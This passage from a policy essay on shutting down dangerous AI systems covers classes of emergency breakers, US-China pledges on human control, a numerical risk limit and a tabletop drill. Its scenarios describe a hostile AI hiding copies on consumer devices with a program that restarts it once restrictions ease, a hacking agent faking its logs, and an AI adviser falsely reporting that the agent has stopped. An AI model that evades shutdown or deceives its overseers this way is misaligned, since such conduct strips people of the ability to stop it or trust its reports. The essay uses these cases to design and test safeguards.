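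| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic breakers for class 2 because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. Cutting power on that scale could affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people may have lost the ability to respond.

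The distinction explains why a quick reset can be dangerous. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a hostile system hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that restrictions are easing, the program restarts the system.

But officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. The hacking agent's false logs might look like a software fault for hours. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important but leaves it for later work. A cautious design would let the breaker trip automatically in both cases but require a person to approve the restart.

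His suggested threshold is also debatable. Ideally, he would move to a higher class once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the measure would cause. If an agent is spreading, waiting that long could mean a shutdown prevents much less of the loss. Expected future damage would be a better guide, though harder for officials to estimate.

### Pledges of human control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control of these weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t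 give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

Accounts differ on the next commitment, two years later. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing a narrower agreement, covering only a "major military operation". China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement but reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would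 work.

An agreement from September may be more useful in a shutdown. China and the US said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). One government could use it to ask the other to stop machines on its territory, or to explain that a sudden outage was not an attack. The public statements contain few details.

None of these pledges gives anyone the power to stop an AI system, and copying the nuclear wording into a shutdown rule could do harm. Requiring human approval before a nuclear launch prevents a drastic mistake, but if every shutdown needed approval, the automatic breakers would be disabled and a dangerous system would keep running. Human approval matters most when deciding whether to restart the system.

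### Final approval and a numerical limit

A person who gives the final approval may still have little control over the decision if an AI system has selected the facts, ruled out some options and set the pace. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had promised human control without agreeing on what it meant in practice. Some feared that AI analysis meant to give leaders more time would instead encourage them to decide faster.

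In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want governments to measure the safety of the whole arrangement. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. They model this on civil nuclear power, where American regulators had by 1986 set a limit of one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once every 20 years. Automatic checks miss the error one time in 1,000, and human operators miss it one time in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of one in 20 million a year, which is within the limit of one in 10 million. But if the operators check the warning with the same AI, they might miss half of the errors that get past the automatic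 checks. The risk is then one in 40,000 a year, 250 times the limit, even though a person still approves every step.

This is the proposal's main strength, because it exposes a safeguard that exists only in form. But nobody can check such a small number against experience. Eighty years without an accidental launch would rule out only a risk above about 4% a year, with 95% confidence. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly and that a confident estimate may be impossible. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

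A shutdown system would need limits on both false stops and missed alarms, because one that never stopped anything would meet a limit on false stops alone.

### A drill for the hacking agent

A drill based on RAND's two-turn format would test most of these safeguards together. In it, the agent from the opening example has broken into a few hundred organisations while its false logs show nothing wrong. The firm running the agent has accepted a rental contract that lets the data centre isolate the machines the firm uses, so the first step doesn't depend on an emergency law. The players' usual AI tools are switched off.

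| Time | Who speaks or acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Security chiefs at two hospitals and a water company call the government's cyber agency, which activates the agreed trigger | Their own login records, which lead to the same rented machines |
| 0:10 | The data centre's duty manager blocks traffic from those machines but leaves them running to preserve evidence | A traffic meter that the agent cannot reach |
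| 0:30 | A bank's fraud officer | Payments in the bank's own ledger for consulting work that nobody ordered |
| 0:40 | A government investigator | A random sample of the victims' records, read by people |
| 0:50 | An engineer from the model's developer, who first declares the company's interest | Knowledge of how the model behaves |
| 1:00 | The manager of the firm running the agent | The firm's logs, which the group treats as possibly false |
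| 1:10 | The official in charge writes down a preferred option and the chance that the agent is out of control | Everything heard so far |
| 1:15 | An analyst presents a report from another developer's AI adviser | Only the victims' and the bank's data, with a record that a person can check behind each claim |
| 1:30 | The assigned opponent argues against the option the group prefers | The weakest points in the evidence |
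| 1:45 | The official decides | The written estimate, and any reason for changing it |

The official can restore the connection, keep the block, switch off the rented machines or ask for the whole data centre to be disconnected. If nobody decides by 2:00, the block stays, and the duty manager saves a copy of the evidence and then switches off the rented machines. The data centre stays on for its other customers. The official and an independent engineer must both sign before the agent is restarted.

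In the second turn, the hospitals report new logins from machines in another country. The players must decide whom to call in that country and what evidence to share, and they learn whether anyone kept a list of the credentials to cancel.

The organisers should also run a version in which the logins come from a security company that the victims' insurer hired to test their defences. In that case, the right decision is to lift the block quickly. In a third version, the AI adviser wrongly reports that the agent has stopped, and the organisers compare the official's written estimate from 1:10 with the final decision to see how much the false report changed the official's judgement.
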